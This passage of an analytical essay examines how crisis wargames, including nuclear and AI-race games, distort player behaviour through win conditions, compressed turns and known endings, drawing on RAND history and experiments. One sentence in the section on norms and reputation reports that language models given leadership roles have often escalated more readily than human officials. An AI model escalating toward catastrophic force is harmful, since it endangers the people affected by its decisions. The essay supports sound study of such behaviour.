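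Neither objection supports the claim that players are too aggressive. At worst, some of the 26 games are weak evidence of restraint because the players had little temptation to act aggressively. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling, said during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis showed how realistic those games were. One official's remark is weak evidence, but few people have been able to compare such games with a real crisis.

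Pauly also found that these officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. Neither group had anything real to lose, so the lack of real stakes alone can't explain the difference. Who played mattered a great deal here, and a game with student players would have misrepresented how officials behave even in games.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts a similar split at RAND in the 1950s, where mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their games while social scientists held back. The article attributes this to the greater realism and emotional force of the social scientists' games. Many of RAND's researchers had fled or lived through the Second World War, so they could already imagine a destroyed city.

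### RAND's argument about crisis games

In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about the value of crisis games in drafts sent through RAND's internal mail. Levine republished the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). He had complained that games combine "ersatz history," meaning invented scenarios, with "ersatz people," who lack the characteristics of the leaders they play. He also feared that readers would mistake a game's result for a confirmed conclusion about policy. In reply to the complaint about history, Jones proposed starting from today's newspapers and adding only future equipment. He admitted that this was imperfect but said there were worse methods, such as planning to fight the last war again.

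Schelling defended games for a different reason. He thought a game needs at least two groups making decisions, who don't know everything the others are planning. Separate teams can bargain, bluff and misunderstand each other, while a single analyst can't be surprised by his own plan or misread his own signal. Schelling thought some things could be learned only this way. He compared it to drawing a picture with a hidden face. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find because he put it there, so he has to show the picture to somebody else.

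In Schelling's view, an accidental war between two teams that misread each other may be a useful finding. But that holds only if real governments could misread each other in the same way, and Averch and Lavin's report from the same year shows how easily a game can exaggerate such misreading. In their three games, the Soviet side seized territory or exploited a crisis on the edge of Europe, and the American side tried to restore the original situation. Jones had designed the procedures, and Levine was among the players.

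All three crises escalated. The American players started with small military steps, but the Soviet players matched each one. The Americans decided that more small steps were useless and took a large one. The Soviet players wanted only minor political gains, so matching every move soon exposed them to risks vastly disproportionate to what they could win. Averch and Lavin observed that this tit-for-tat was more common in the games than in history. During the real Cuban crisis, for example, the Soviet Union could have responded by putting pressure on West Berlin but did not.

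They attributed much of the escalation to how the teams had to communicate. The teams could exchange only formal notes and "hot-line" messages, all through the facilitators. They could not have an ambassador speak privately or send an agent whose statements the government could later deny. Notes alone looked weak, so players added military moves to them. The facilitators also played every other country while knowing both sides' secrets. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Cold War crises had appealed to game designers partly because the two superpowers mattered so much more than other states, whose actions the facilitators could invent. In one of the three games, each side misjudged a smaller country's loyalty, and the facilitators then changed that country's behavior to keep the crisis going.

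Averch and Lavin thought that a real crisis might escalate much more slowly, but called it "moot" whether the escalation would stop at a lower level, because both superpowers had so much at stake in Europe. Their account supports Rubel's claim about aggression but suggests a different cause. Players struggled to understand each other through formal notes, and would have done so even if they had expected to face an election.

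The third game also included a partial chain of command. On the American side, one pair played the president and the Secretary of State. Another pair played the Secretary of Defense and the military's chief of staff, and proposed military moves for the first pair to accept or reject. Averch and Lavin preferred this arrangement, but they report similar moves on both sides in all three games. Having advisers who could object did not visibly prevent escalation, though with three games in three different places, this is only a hint that adding subordinates may not be enough to prevent it.

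### Hundreds of games

Researchers have since run games often enough to count the results. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used an online game called SIGNAL, in which three strangers run imaginary countries on a map of hexagons. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Players compete over five rounds for the highest score, earning points for building, gathering resources and holding territory. The data covered 425 games and 1,275 players, of whom 850 had nuclear weapons. In about half the games, the nuclear-armed players had only high-yield weapons, while in the others they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

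For comparison, 208 people answered a survey based on similar situations and recommended actions to their country's leader. Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. These weapons clearly did in the survey but made almost no difference in the game.

Reddie and Goldblum report logistic regressions instead of percentages, but their results can also be converted to show how often people used nuclear weapons at all. Where players had only high-yield weapons, the log odds of nuclear use in a game were 0.981. This gives odds of e^0.981, or about 2.67 to 1, and a probability of 2.67 / 3.67, or 73 percent. In the matching version of the survey, the log odds were −0.722, so about 33 percent of respondents recommended a nuclear option.

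A SIGNAL game counts as nuclear if either of two players uses a nuclear weapon in any round, while the survey counts individuals, so the more than twofold difference between their rates doesn't show that playing a game makes people that much more willing to use nuclear weapons. The log odds that a given nuclear-armed player was the first to use one were −0.560, which corresponds to a probability of about 36 percent, close to the survey's figure. This is a minimum for the share of players willing to go first, because some of the others might have done so if their opponent hadn't. When smaller weapons were available, the rate of first use was still about 37 percent, while the share of survey respondents who recommended some nuclear option rose to 64 percent.

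Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, but far fewer made a nuclear option their top choice, about 9 percent when only high-yield weapons were available and 15 percent when smaller ones were too. The game's players therefore look more aggressive than the survey's respondents, about as aggressive, or less aggressive, depending on which figures are compared. Neither group answered to anyone for the result, so the comparison can't show how accountability would have affected their choices.

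Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game that was much more like a meeting. Their 580 players formed 115 teams at universities, military colleges and laboratories in several countries, and online. More than half of the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state, chose a head of state and ministers, and wrote a joint response to a crisis. The game had no score or opposing team, and nobody adjudicated the results.

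In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. No team responded with a nuclear attack, and most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Most teams then launched air and naval attacks, and 81 percent put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 percent used nuclear weapons. One player, playing the head of state, reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team for pushing to use them.

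Even the lowest estimate for an individual in SIGNAL, 36 percent, is four times the rate for these teams. Any of several differences might explain the gap. Team members could talk each other out of a decision and expected each other to give reasons. The SIGNAL players were competing for points, faced a live opponent, and destroyed colored hexagons instead of a described country.

### A norm or a reputation

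Schneider and colleagues think that their players' restraint reflects a strong nuclear taboo, meaning a shared belief that using these weapons first is unacceptable. If so, the restraint is impressive, because breaking the taboo in a game would have killed no one. Players also filled in individual surveys after each scenario, and many gave the same reasons there as in their team's plan, which were to avoid nuclear war "at all cost" or to prevent catastrophic losses. If players had held back only to please their teammates, many more of them would probably have complained in the surveys that the team had been too timid.

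Players may instead have been protecting their reputations in front of colleagues. Rubel describes how players "fight the scenario," objecting to its story or forces in advance so that they have an excuse if they lose, which shows how much they mind looking bad. Lerner and Tetlock's review also suggests that people who know their colleagues' opinions will move toward those opinions. Among colleagues who regard nuclear use as unthinkable, players who want to advance their careers will advise against it, as will those who sincerely oppose it.

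The reputational reasons that Pauly found don't establish why players held back. Players who say that a nuclear attack would ruin America's standing are reasoning within the scenario, but any who fear for their own standing in the Pentagon are unlikely to say so in a recorded discussion. Ludvik points out that the small number of ethical objections counts against a purely moral taboo, although people may not bother to state a belief that everyone in the room shares.

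Some of the restraint also has a simpler explanation, which is that players seem to have taken the scenario seriously and reasoned as a prudent government would. In Pauly's games, the reason they gave most often for restraint was fear of retaliation, even though the retaliation was imaginary. Schelling thought players could become so absorbed that they treated a game as real, or as something that could be. If so, officials don't need a taboo or concern about their colleagues' opinions to keep them from starting a nuclear war in a game. Language models given similar roles have often escalated more readily, so the role alone doesn't ensure this kind of prudence.

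These explanations lead to different predictions about a real crisis. Restraint that comes from a sincere norm or from fear of retaliation should largely carry over, and real deaths might strengthen it. Restraint meant to keep up appearances depends on who is watching. A real president also has to face colleagues, but they may be frightened and angry after an attack, and voters may want revenge. In that case, games would make leaders look more cautious than they are, the opposite of what Rubel claims.

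The teams' use of cyberattacks suggests that restraint in these games was quite specific. Schneider and colleagues gave some teams a cyberweapon that could break into the enemy's nuclear command system and cut off its ability to launch. Such an attack is very risky because a nuclear power may conclude that a first strike is coming. Yet among teams with the weapon in the second scenario, 82 percent of those that were not vulnerable to the same kind of attack used it, and 92 percent of those that were vulnerable did. Just over 30 percent of the teams without the weapon wrote it into their plans anyway.

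Many players said a cyberattack seemed less escalatory than the alternatives, partly because the enemy might not be able to tell who had done it. Some used it to prepare for air strikes or commando raids on the enemy's nuclear forces. Every team that used nuclear weapons had received the cyberweapon. The players included nuclear and cyber experts, so inexperience doesn't explain their enthusiasm for it. But Schneider and colleagues had deliberately made the weapon far more powerful than they thought likely in reality, and an operator might have told a real cabinet that such a tool would probably not work as promised.

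An attack on a rival's AI laboratory is more like these cyberattacks than like a nuclear strike. It is covert, it kills nobody directly, and a player can suggest it without looking monstrous, because there is no seventy-year habit of restraint against it. Officials' caution in nuclear games is therefore poor evidence that players of AI games will hold back. In reality, lawyers, intelligence agencies and unwilling engineers probably do more than any taboo to prevent such attacks, but most AI games leave out all three.

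## Playing to win

Many AI crisis games leave out the people who might stop an attack on a rival. They also give players an extra reason to attack, because attacking can help them win.

The real head of Alphabet wants profits and a high share price, wants to avoid prison, and presumably hopes the world will still be livable in ten years. A game's rules can't cover all of these goals, so designers pick a few results that count as a victory. A determined player then cares about anything else only if it helps or hinders one of those results. In Intelligence Rising, for example, a firm can win on its budget alone. If the facilitator allowed it, Alphabet could win by selling its laboratories for cash, even though this would leave it with no business.

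The game's slides also include an instruction to act as one's character might, and most players probably try to follow it. But acting in character sometimes conflicts with trying to win, and only winning gives players a clear way to tell who did best.

### Trying hard and gaming the game

*Wargames as Data* (2023) says that the consequences of a decision in a wargame matter only as much as the players care about the result, and that the game yields no useful insights if they care too little. For example, a player who doesn't care what happens to Alphabet won't look for a clever way to hide a data center, so the organizers will learn nothing about hidden data centers. Win conditions are one way to make players care.

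Gamesmanship starts when a player exploits something that exists only in the game. A rough test is whether the move would make sense to someone who has never seen the rules. Luring researchers away from Tencent and lying to the company about it would both make sense to that person, but calling every project a "safety institute" because the facilitator gives extra dice for safety would not. Whether a move is gamesmanship therefore doesn't depend on how ruthless it is.

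Anders Frank (2012), in *Gaming the Game*, studied cadets learning ground warfare tactics by playing a wargame. Frank uses "gamer mode" to mean the attitude of a player who does whatever helps them win, even when that interferes with what the game is supposed to teach. Gamer mode came and went in every session he analyzed. The cadets also understood the wargame differently from what their instructors expected, so some may have thought they were doing exactly what the exercise required. Frank looked for occurrences of the attitude in one educational game. His results show that it is easy to find among future officers, but not how much it makes their decisions differ from those they would make in a real battle.

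Frank later ran an experiment on how reward structures affect players' tactics in military wargames. His doctoral thesis, *Gamer Mode* (2015), names explicit rewards and victory conditions as one cause of the attitude. But he also regards gamer mode as a natural way to approach any game, so removing the score might not eliminate it. Players without a score can still count captured territory or destroyed tanks. Frank looks to the instructor to bring them back to the purpose of the exercise. This is hard for the facilitator of an AI game, who may be inventing Beijing's reaction to a cyberattack at the same time.

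Alme and Hvidsten (2022), in *To Learn or not to Learn*, argue that the behavior instructors usually try to prevent is harmless during the game, or even desirable, because it comes with being fully absorbed. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey to separate the experience of playing from the reflection that should follow it. In their view, learning suffers only if students don't switch to reflection in the discussion afterwards.

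This is a good defense of competitive games in a classroom, where a cadet who wins with a silly trick can learn by working out why it would fail in a real battle. The defense is much weaker when researchers want to know what governments would do, because the moves are then the evidence and later discussion can't change them. At best, players can say afterward which moves they made only to win.

Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at the research organization CNA, told a naval conference in 2023 that "winning is the wrong way to look at wargaming." According to Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?*, he thinks a win shows one possible way to succeed, while a loss shows how systems fail. Gamesmanship can hide a bad plan if a team uses a loophole in the rules to escape defeat.

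### A score that counts only winning

Even players who never look for loopholes can make choices that their characters wouldn't. The following example uses invented numbers. A team can race to finish an advanced AI system or wait until its safety tests are complete. Racing raises the team's chance of finishing first, but also the chance of a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Chance if the team races | Chance if it waits | Value if only a win scores | Value to the real leader |
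|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins safely | 50% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| A rival wins safely | 20% | 70% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Catastrophe | 30% | 10% | 0 | −10 |

If only a win scores, racing is worth 0.5 and waiting 0.2, so the team should race. With the real leader's values, the results are:

racing = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.38

waiting = 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.38

Now the team should wait. The chances are the same in both calculations, and the player may be reasoning well in both. The choice changes because catastrophe counts as no worse than second place in the game.

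Much milder numbers than −10 would also make waiting the better choice. If a rival's safe win is worth *v* and a catastrophe is worth −*c*, racing is better only when 0.3 is greater than 0.5*v* + 0.2*c*. If second place is worth nothing, so that *v* is 0, a catastrophe worth −2 is enough to make waiting better. If a rival's safe win is worth 0.6, the two options tie when a catastrophe is worth 0, and anything worse favors waiting.

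Designers often try to solve the problem by declaring that everyone loses in a catastrophe, as Intelligence Rising does, but a team that comes second also loses. Suppose that Tencent is far behind and has no chance of winning if it waits, while a reckless launch would give it a 10 percent chance of winning and a 90 percent chance of ending civilization. If only winning counts, Tencent should launch. The score gives players no reason to refuse, though they may still do so because they care about the imaginary world or would feel foolish destroying it.

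*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to show how much playing to win can matter. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, just as it is under a score that counts only winning.

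A team that trims its precautions slightly is more likely to finish first, but its AI is also more dangerous if it wins. The less the team minds a rival's success, which the model calls enmity (*e*), the less it gains by cutting precautions. If there are two teams, capability varies randomly between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the model has an equilibrium in which both choose a safety level of 1/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. Neither team would gain by changing its safety level alone. With an enmity of 1, both choose 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety, and no races end in disaster. Real players don't calculate equilibria, but a designer could turn a reckless game into a careful one by changing what second place is worth, without changing the technology in the scenario.

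In this model, a disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They gave a safe win a value of 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, with no upper limit on *C*. (In the example above, *W* is 0.4 and *C* is 10.) Two states each decide whether to race or to pause and develop the technology safely. The researchers assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins.

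Their formulas give two thresholds for *C* when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little technological uncertainty. Above about 1.6, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses, and above about 8.9, it does better to pause even if its rival races. Between them, the outcome depends on trust, because each state wants to pause but fears that the other won't.

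A score that counts only winning sets *C* to zero. In this model, evenly matched teams then do better by racing, whatever the other team does, so trusting each other would not change their choice. If negotiations between the American and Chinese teams fail in a game scored this way, that is weak evidence that real negotiations would fail.

### Win conditions in The Endgame

The Endgame, a game about AI that D. Scott Phoenix designed in 2026, shows why designers don't simply drop the score. It is a megagame, a large role-play with many teams in one room. About 40 players represented AI companies, investors, governments, the public and the AI itself. They made deals and announced actions over three rounds, and a game master decided what happened.

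A game designer who attended a preview in Berkeley wanted to build a more detailed version but got stuck on the win conditions. A race to some number of points made no sense to him. If superintelligent AI could destroy everyone, letting a team win by controlling a certain share of the world's data centers would defeat the purpose of the exercise. He considered having no win conditions and just watching what people did, which seemed more scientific to him, but he thought players would find it unsatisfying.

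His other option was to give every faction its own goal, which the others would probably know. If the AI achieved its goal, everyone else would lose. Some board games already work this way, and their players have to cooperate against a common threat while looking for chances to sabotage one another.

Giving each team its own goal can remove part of the distortion. For example, the US government might win if no hostile power controls a superintelligence, and Alphabet might win if it stays profitable. Both can succeed in the same game, so neither has to treat the other's success as a defeat. If the government's goal is instead to stay ahead of China, the full distortion returns, because the government has to treat China's success as a defeat. The shared loss if the AI wins doesn't help much then, since a team that can no longer reach its own goal has nothing left to lose.

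A simulation from Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, gives each team its own win condition. It covers mid-2026 to mid-2028 in six rounds, and an AI model updates four metrics for each team after every round. The metrics are private, unlike the goals in the proposed version of The Endgame. This is realistic, because governments often misjudge what their rivals want. But one win condition is to maintain AI leadership, so the team that has it must race whether or not the real organization would.

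The designer may have been too pessimistic about games without a score. The teams in Schneider and colleagues' nuclear crisis game argued hard without one, though many of the players were professionals and had a definite task to complete. At the preview of The Endgame, the three players who represented the public did little but grumble and worry for two rounds, then launched a coup against the US government. The game never resolved the coup. Boredom is at least as likely an explanation for it as a wish to win, so dropping the score would not have prevented it.

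### When coming first is a real aim

One objection is that real firms and states also compete for rank. An AI company that launches second may lose customers, investors and its best researchers to the company that launched first. Governments value being ahead of their rivals partly for its own sake. Roussel and colleagues assume that states care mainly about survival, prosperity and their position in the international system. If they are right, a victory condition represents a real motive, and removing it would make the players less realistic.

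The reply is partly right, but the same list also includes survival and prosperity. A score that counts only winning reflects the concern for position but leaves out the other two. A victory condition is realistic only if the real actor cares so much about rank that little else affects the decision.

Even an actor who dreads a catastrophe might behave this way in some circumstances. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every player equally, and the player who moves second faces the same risk of it whether it acts or not. The expected harm from catastrophe is therefore the same for both of that player's choices and cancels out when they are compared. The same would happen in the illustrative example if the rival were going to race anyway, so that waiting left the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent. Waiting would then give the team a 10 percent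 chance of winning and the rival a 60 percent chance. With the real leader's values, racing would still be worth −2.38, but waiting would be worth 0.1 + 0.36 − 3 = −2.54. Racing would be better by 0.16, however severe the catastrophe.

So playing for the score can lead to the right choice for the wrong reason. A real leader should wait if one actor's restraint makes the world safer, as in the original example, and race if it doesn't. A player who is trying to win should race in both cases. Scenario writers and facilitators usually settle whether restraint helps when they decide how the other teams' projects turn out, often without anyone noticing.

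A firm may also hurry for reasons unrelated to rank. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest between labs from two other reasons to cut corners. Money is worth more now than later, and much of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the firm. Both reasons would apply even to a company with no competitors. A prize for finishing first represents only the contest, although it may lead players to the same decision.

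### A race for a prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), shows how people behave when the rules reward rank. The researchers recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end got 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize.

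A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all the points from the race. In one version, the chance of this was 90 percent if the winner had chosen Unsafe in every round and 30 percent if the winner had done so in a third of the rounds. In the other versions, the maximum chance was 60 percent or 10 percent.

The prize made taking a little risk very attractive. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and collects 110.4 points, with a 10 percent chance of losing them, for an average of about 99. Choosing Unsafe every time against the same opponent would average only about 12 points. Participants often chose Unsafe at every level of risk.

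Fernández Domingos and Han did not find that people were more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, or that people who disliked risk in a separate task chose Unsafe less often, though they had predicted both. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponents and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

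The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and depended on which other variables were in the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. These findings were also exploratory, and results that researchers didn't predict in advance are more likely to be flukes.

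Every participant had a rival and a prize, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen Safe without them. But Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments on contests in which people often took more risks when the winner got a larger share of the reward. A victory condition therefore probably increases risk-taking in AI games too, and real markets probably do the same when they reward the leader as steeply. In the experiment, however, the risk fell only on the player who took it, while a catastrophe in an AI game would hit everyone.

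### Checking a score against a real motive

Checking whether a game's score matches real motives requires measuring how much the real actors value each outcome. A model of AI agreements in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of continued cooperation between two powers at 1 and expresses the value of winning the race relative to it. A value of 2 would mean that a government considers winning twice as good as continued cooperation. A game that rewards only victory gives cooperation no value, so no finite number on this scale could represent the game's scoring.

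Researchers could ask officials, before they see any game rules, what risk of catastrophe they would accept to win themselves rather than let a rival win safely. Someone with the values in the illustrative example should accept at most 3.6 percent, since 0.964 × 1 + 0.036 × (−10) is about 0.6, the value of a rival's safe win. A player who cares only about winning should accept any risk below 100 percent. The usual victory condition would badly misrepresent officials if most answered 3 percent, but it would be a fair approximation if most answered 60 percent.

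These answers would be hypothetical, so what firms and governments actually give up for rank would be better evidence. A company that turned down a profitable partnership because its rival would gain more from it would show that it cares about rank itself. If a company slows down when a rival credibly promises to slow down too, it was probably racing out of fear of being overtaken. One that keeps its pace may want the early profits, or may want to lead for its own sake, and its internal documents might show which.

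Organizers can also test the score's effect directly. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that the same scenario can be played with different win conditions for each player. It also warns that badly balanced victory points can lead to implausible behavior, although the warning concerns AI players. If experienced executives raced just as often when the rules rewarded only first place as when there was no score, the score would be adding little to the motives they brought with them. If they raced only when the rules rewarded it, we would learn more about the effect of the rules than about their companies.

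## Compressed turns and a known last move

Players may also race because they are short of time. An afternoon game covers months or years of invented events, and players know roughly when it will end. Squeezing years into minutes limits what they can do, while knowing when the game will end changes their incentives, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Both effects are strongest in the last half hour, so they are easy to mistake for each other.

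### One policy a year

Each turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years and gives each team two policy actions, so the US government gets one major policy a year. Elections come every second turn, which gives a president four actions per term for AI safety, Taiwan, unemployment and everything else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that US players sometimes use their actions before an election purely to win it. If they use a whole turn this way, they have two actions left in the term for governing.

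The designers limited the actions to make attention scarce, as it is for a real president. But a real president has thousands of officials working at the same time. While the White House deals with Taiwan, the Commerce Department can write rules on chip exports and a court can hear a challenge to last year's rules. In the game, two or three people have to do all of this, one item at a time. The limit affects the companies less, because teams can assign their AI researchers without using up a policy action. Alphabet's main business therefore advances every turn, while regulation mostly advances only when somebody uses an action on it.

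This probably explains part of the facilitators' finding that governments in the game are slow and mostly react to existing problems. The facilitators also found that government players struggled to invent effective regulations. A ministry would have staff and outside experts to draft them, so the players' inexperience may matter as much as the time pressure.

The AI Futures Project's exercise moves more slowly, but a 30-minute round still represents a few months. Over three months, one official works about 520 hours, roughly a thousand times the length of the round. In that time, lawyers might find that a plan is illegal, somebody might leak it, and an ambassador might learn privately that the other side would settle for less. Intelligence Rising uses dice to simulate some of these events. When the US team tries to nationalize a company, the facilitator may require a roll to represent opposition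 in Congress or a lawsuit by the company. The roll can block the policy, but it doesn't make the players wait eighteen months for a verdict while the technology changes.

Games also distort treaty negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first agreements limiting nuclear arms from November 1969 to May 1972. In a four-hour session with six turns, those two and a half years would take about 50 minutes, and the negotiators would have to run their countries at the same time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that last-minute negotiations usually failed to produce terms that satisfied both states. But players don't need a legislature to ratify what they sign, and they can agree to inspections in one sentence without saying who will inspect what. If the teams put little effort into verifying a treaty, the facilitator may make cheating easier. A game may therefore produce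 too many treaties and also too many that fail.

Long turns can also make escalation look sudden. Suppose China blockades Taiwan. A real American president could warn Beijing as the ships left port, then send American ships, and keep talking throughout. In the game, all teams commit to their actions at the same time each turn, so the US team may not be able to respond until the blockade is well established, when a small response will seem pointless. In 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers first favored an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the group took about five days to settle on a blockade instead. Players whose turn covers three months could easily act on their first idea.

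RAND's Robot Insurgency mostly avoids this problem because its two hours represent only two meetings, and a real National Security Council meeting could well last an hour. But the participants still can't use the week between the meetings.

### Fast commanders and a missing government

Organizers can also speed up one part of a government and leave the rest at its normal pace, as they did in the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. The college was using the game to study how quickly military commanders could decide when computer networks connected them. In the scenario, war was about to break out, and the American side had to act fast in the first exchanges to avoid catastrophic casualties. The official report credited the networks with the victory, but the hurried national leadership had also helped make it possible.

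An invented example shows how much the unrealistic leadership Rubel objected to could matter. Suppose that networks cut the commanders' planning time from twelve hours to two. If the president approves the attack in one hour, the total time falls from 13 hours to 3, or 77 percent. If approval takes three days, it falls from 84 hours to 74, or 12 percent, and the enemy may well strike first anyway. The networks save ten hours in both cases, but they look decisive only when the president approves the attack quickly.

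The game could still show that networks made commanders faster, though not that faster commanders would win a war. Rubel points out that players in such games really do pass information and orders through a command system, even though the war is imaginary. An observer with a stopwatch can measure how long that takes.

Rubel also explains that few games include detailed play at both levels because national leaders who are free to decide as they like tend to constrain or disrupt the military play below them. If a president spent two days consulting allies, for example, the officers would have nothing to do. Designers of AI games have the same problem, since a realistic Congress could delay the Alphabet team for hours.

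### Does hurrying make people reckless?

Players who have ten minutes to agree on a strategy may also choose differently because they feel rushed. The experiments don't support a general rule that rushed players take more risks.

Belli and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 results from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. About 82 of the results pointed toward more risk-taking under time pressure and 131 toward less. The direction depended partly on the task. Time pressure made people more cautious when they read about a risk than when they learned about it from experience, and when the outcome was framed as a loss instead of a gain. Players in a crisis game mostly read about risks, and many of those risks are losses, so on this evidence hurrying could well make them more cautious.

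In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) tested about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a sure amount and a 50 percent chance of a larger one. Some had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait seven or twenty seconds before answering. When they could win money, the hurried group gambled less often than the delayed group (61 percent of choices compared with 67 percent). When they could lose money, the hurried group gambled more often (53 percent compared with 46 percent).

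The result for losses seems to come from the forced delay making people careful, not from haste making them reckless. One of the Austrian experiments included a third group with no time constraint, and that group gambled on losses in about 45 percent of choices, as often as the hurried group. The group that had to wait gambled in under 40 percent. In two smaller experiments reported in *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher and colleagues found that time pressure made people more cautious about losses and had no effect on gains.

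Research on cooperation has been no more conclusive. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people in a four-person game gave more to a common project when they had to decide quickly, which suggested that people cooperate by instinct. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of the experiment, all with plans registered in advance. In the original data, the hurried group gave 8.6 percentage points more than the other group, but in the new runs it gave 0.37 points less, which is practically no difference.

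About 66 percent of the people in the hurried group missed the time limit. Leaving out everyone who broke the time rules, as the original analysis did, brought back a difference of about 10 points. But that left only people who answered fast in the hurried group, and they may have been more generous to begin with.

All these experiments measured decisions that people made alone, in seconds. A team with ten minutes has time to argue, and the main thing it lacks is information that would take weeks to collect. So if teams in AI games sign bad treaties in a hurry, the cause is more likely to be this missing information than a general tendency of hurried people to gamble or betray each other.

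### Why the last round is different

More time would not remove the effect of a known ending. Suppose Alphabet and Tencent agree to complete all safety tests before releasing new AI systems. In each round, either company can secretly break the agreement. Alphabet's payoffs are as follows, and Tencent's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Tencent keeps the agreement | Tencent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
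| Alphabet keeps the agreement | 3 | 0 |
| Alphabet breaks it | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Alphabet and Tencent each earn more in that round by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. But if both break it, each gets 1 instead of 3.

Repeating the game can solve the problem. Suppose that both companies keep the agreement until someone breaks it, and then never cooperate again. Breaking it now gains Alphabet 5 − 3 = 2 points, but costs it 3 − 1 = 2 points in every later round. Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another one. Keeping the agreement then earns an average of 3/(1 − *p*) in total, and breaking it earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping it is at least as good if

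*p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If another round is 75 percent likely, Alphabet can expect 12 points from keeping the agreement and 8 from breaking it. In a known last round, *p* is zero, so Alphabet can expect 3 points from keeping the agreement and 5 from breaking it. Under this last-turn effect, the threat of never cooperating again no longer deters Alphabet from breaking the agreement.

In theory, if both companies know that the game has six rounds, they will both break the agreement in round six. Nothing they do in round five can then change what happens in round six, so they have no reason to keep the agreement in round five either. The same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, implies that two perfectly selfish and rational players, each certain that the other is too, will cheat from the start. They earn 6 points each, when keeping the agreement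 throughout would have earned them 18 each.

Leaving the exact ending vague doesn't prevent this if players know the latest turn on which the game could end. Someone told that a session lasts four to six turns may be unsure whether turn five is the last, but knows that turn six would be, so the argument can start there. A real rivalry between states has no such limit on its length.

### What people do when they know the end

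In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó tested the effect of a known end by having 390 students in Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money. Some games lasted exactly four rounds. In others, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing. These games also lasted four rounds on average, so any difference had to come from the known ending. The table shows how often students cooperated once they had played a few games.

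| Round | Exactly four rounds | Die decides whether to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

In the fourth round, students who knew it was the last cooperated about as rarely as students who played only one round. Those who might face each other again cooperated more than three times as often. Knowing when the game would end also made a difference in the first round, but a much smaller one.

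Dal Bó also tested the threshold, using two sets of payoffs and a 50 percent chance of another round. By the formula above, cooperation needed a chance of at least 54 percent under the first set and 45 percent under the second. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds under the first set and 19 percent under the second. Even 19 percent is low, so a high enough chance of another round makes cooperation possible without making it likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people much more practice, between 23 and 77 repeated games each, but many still failed to cooperate when they could have sustained it.

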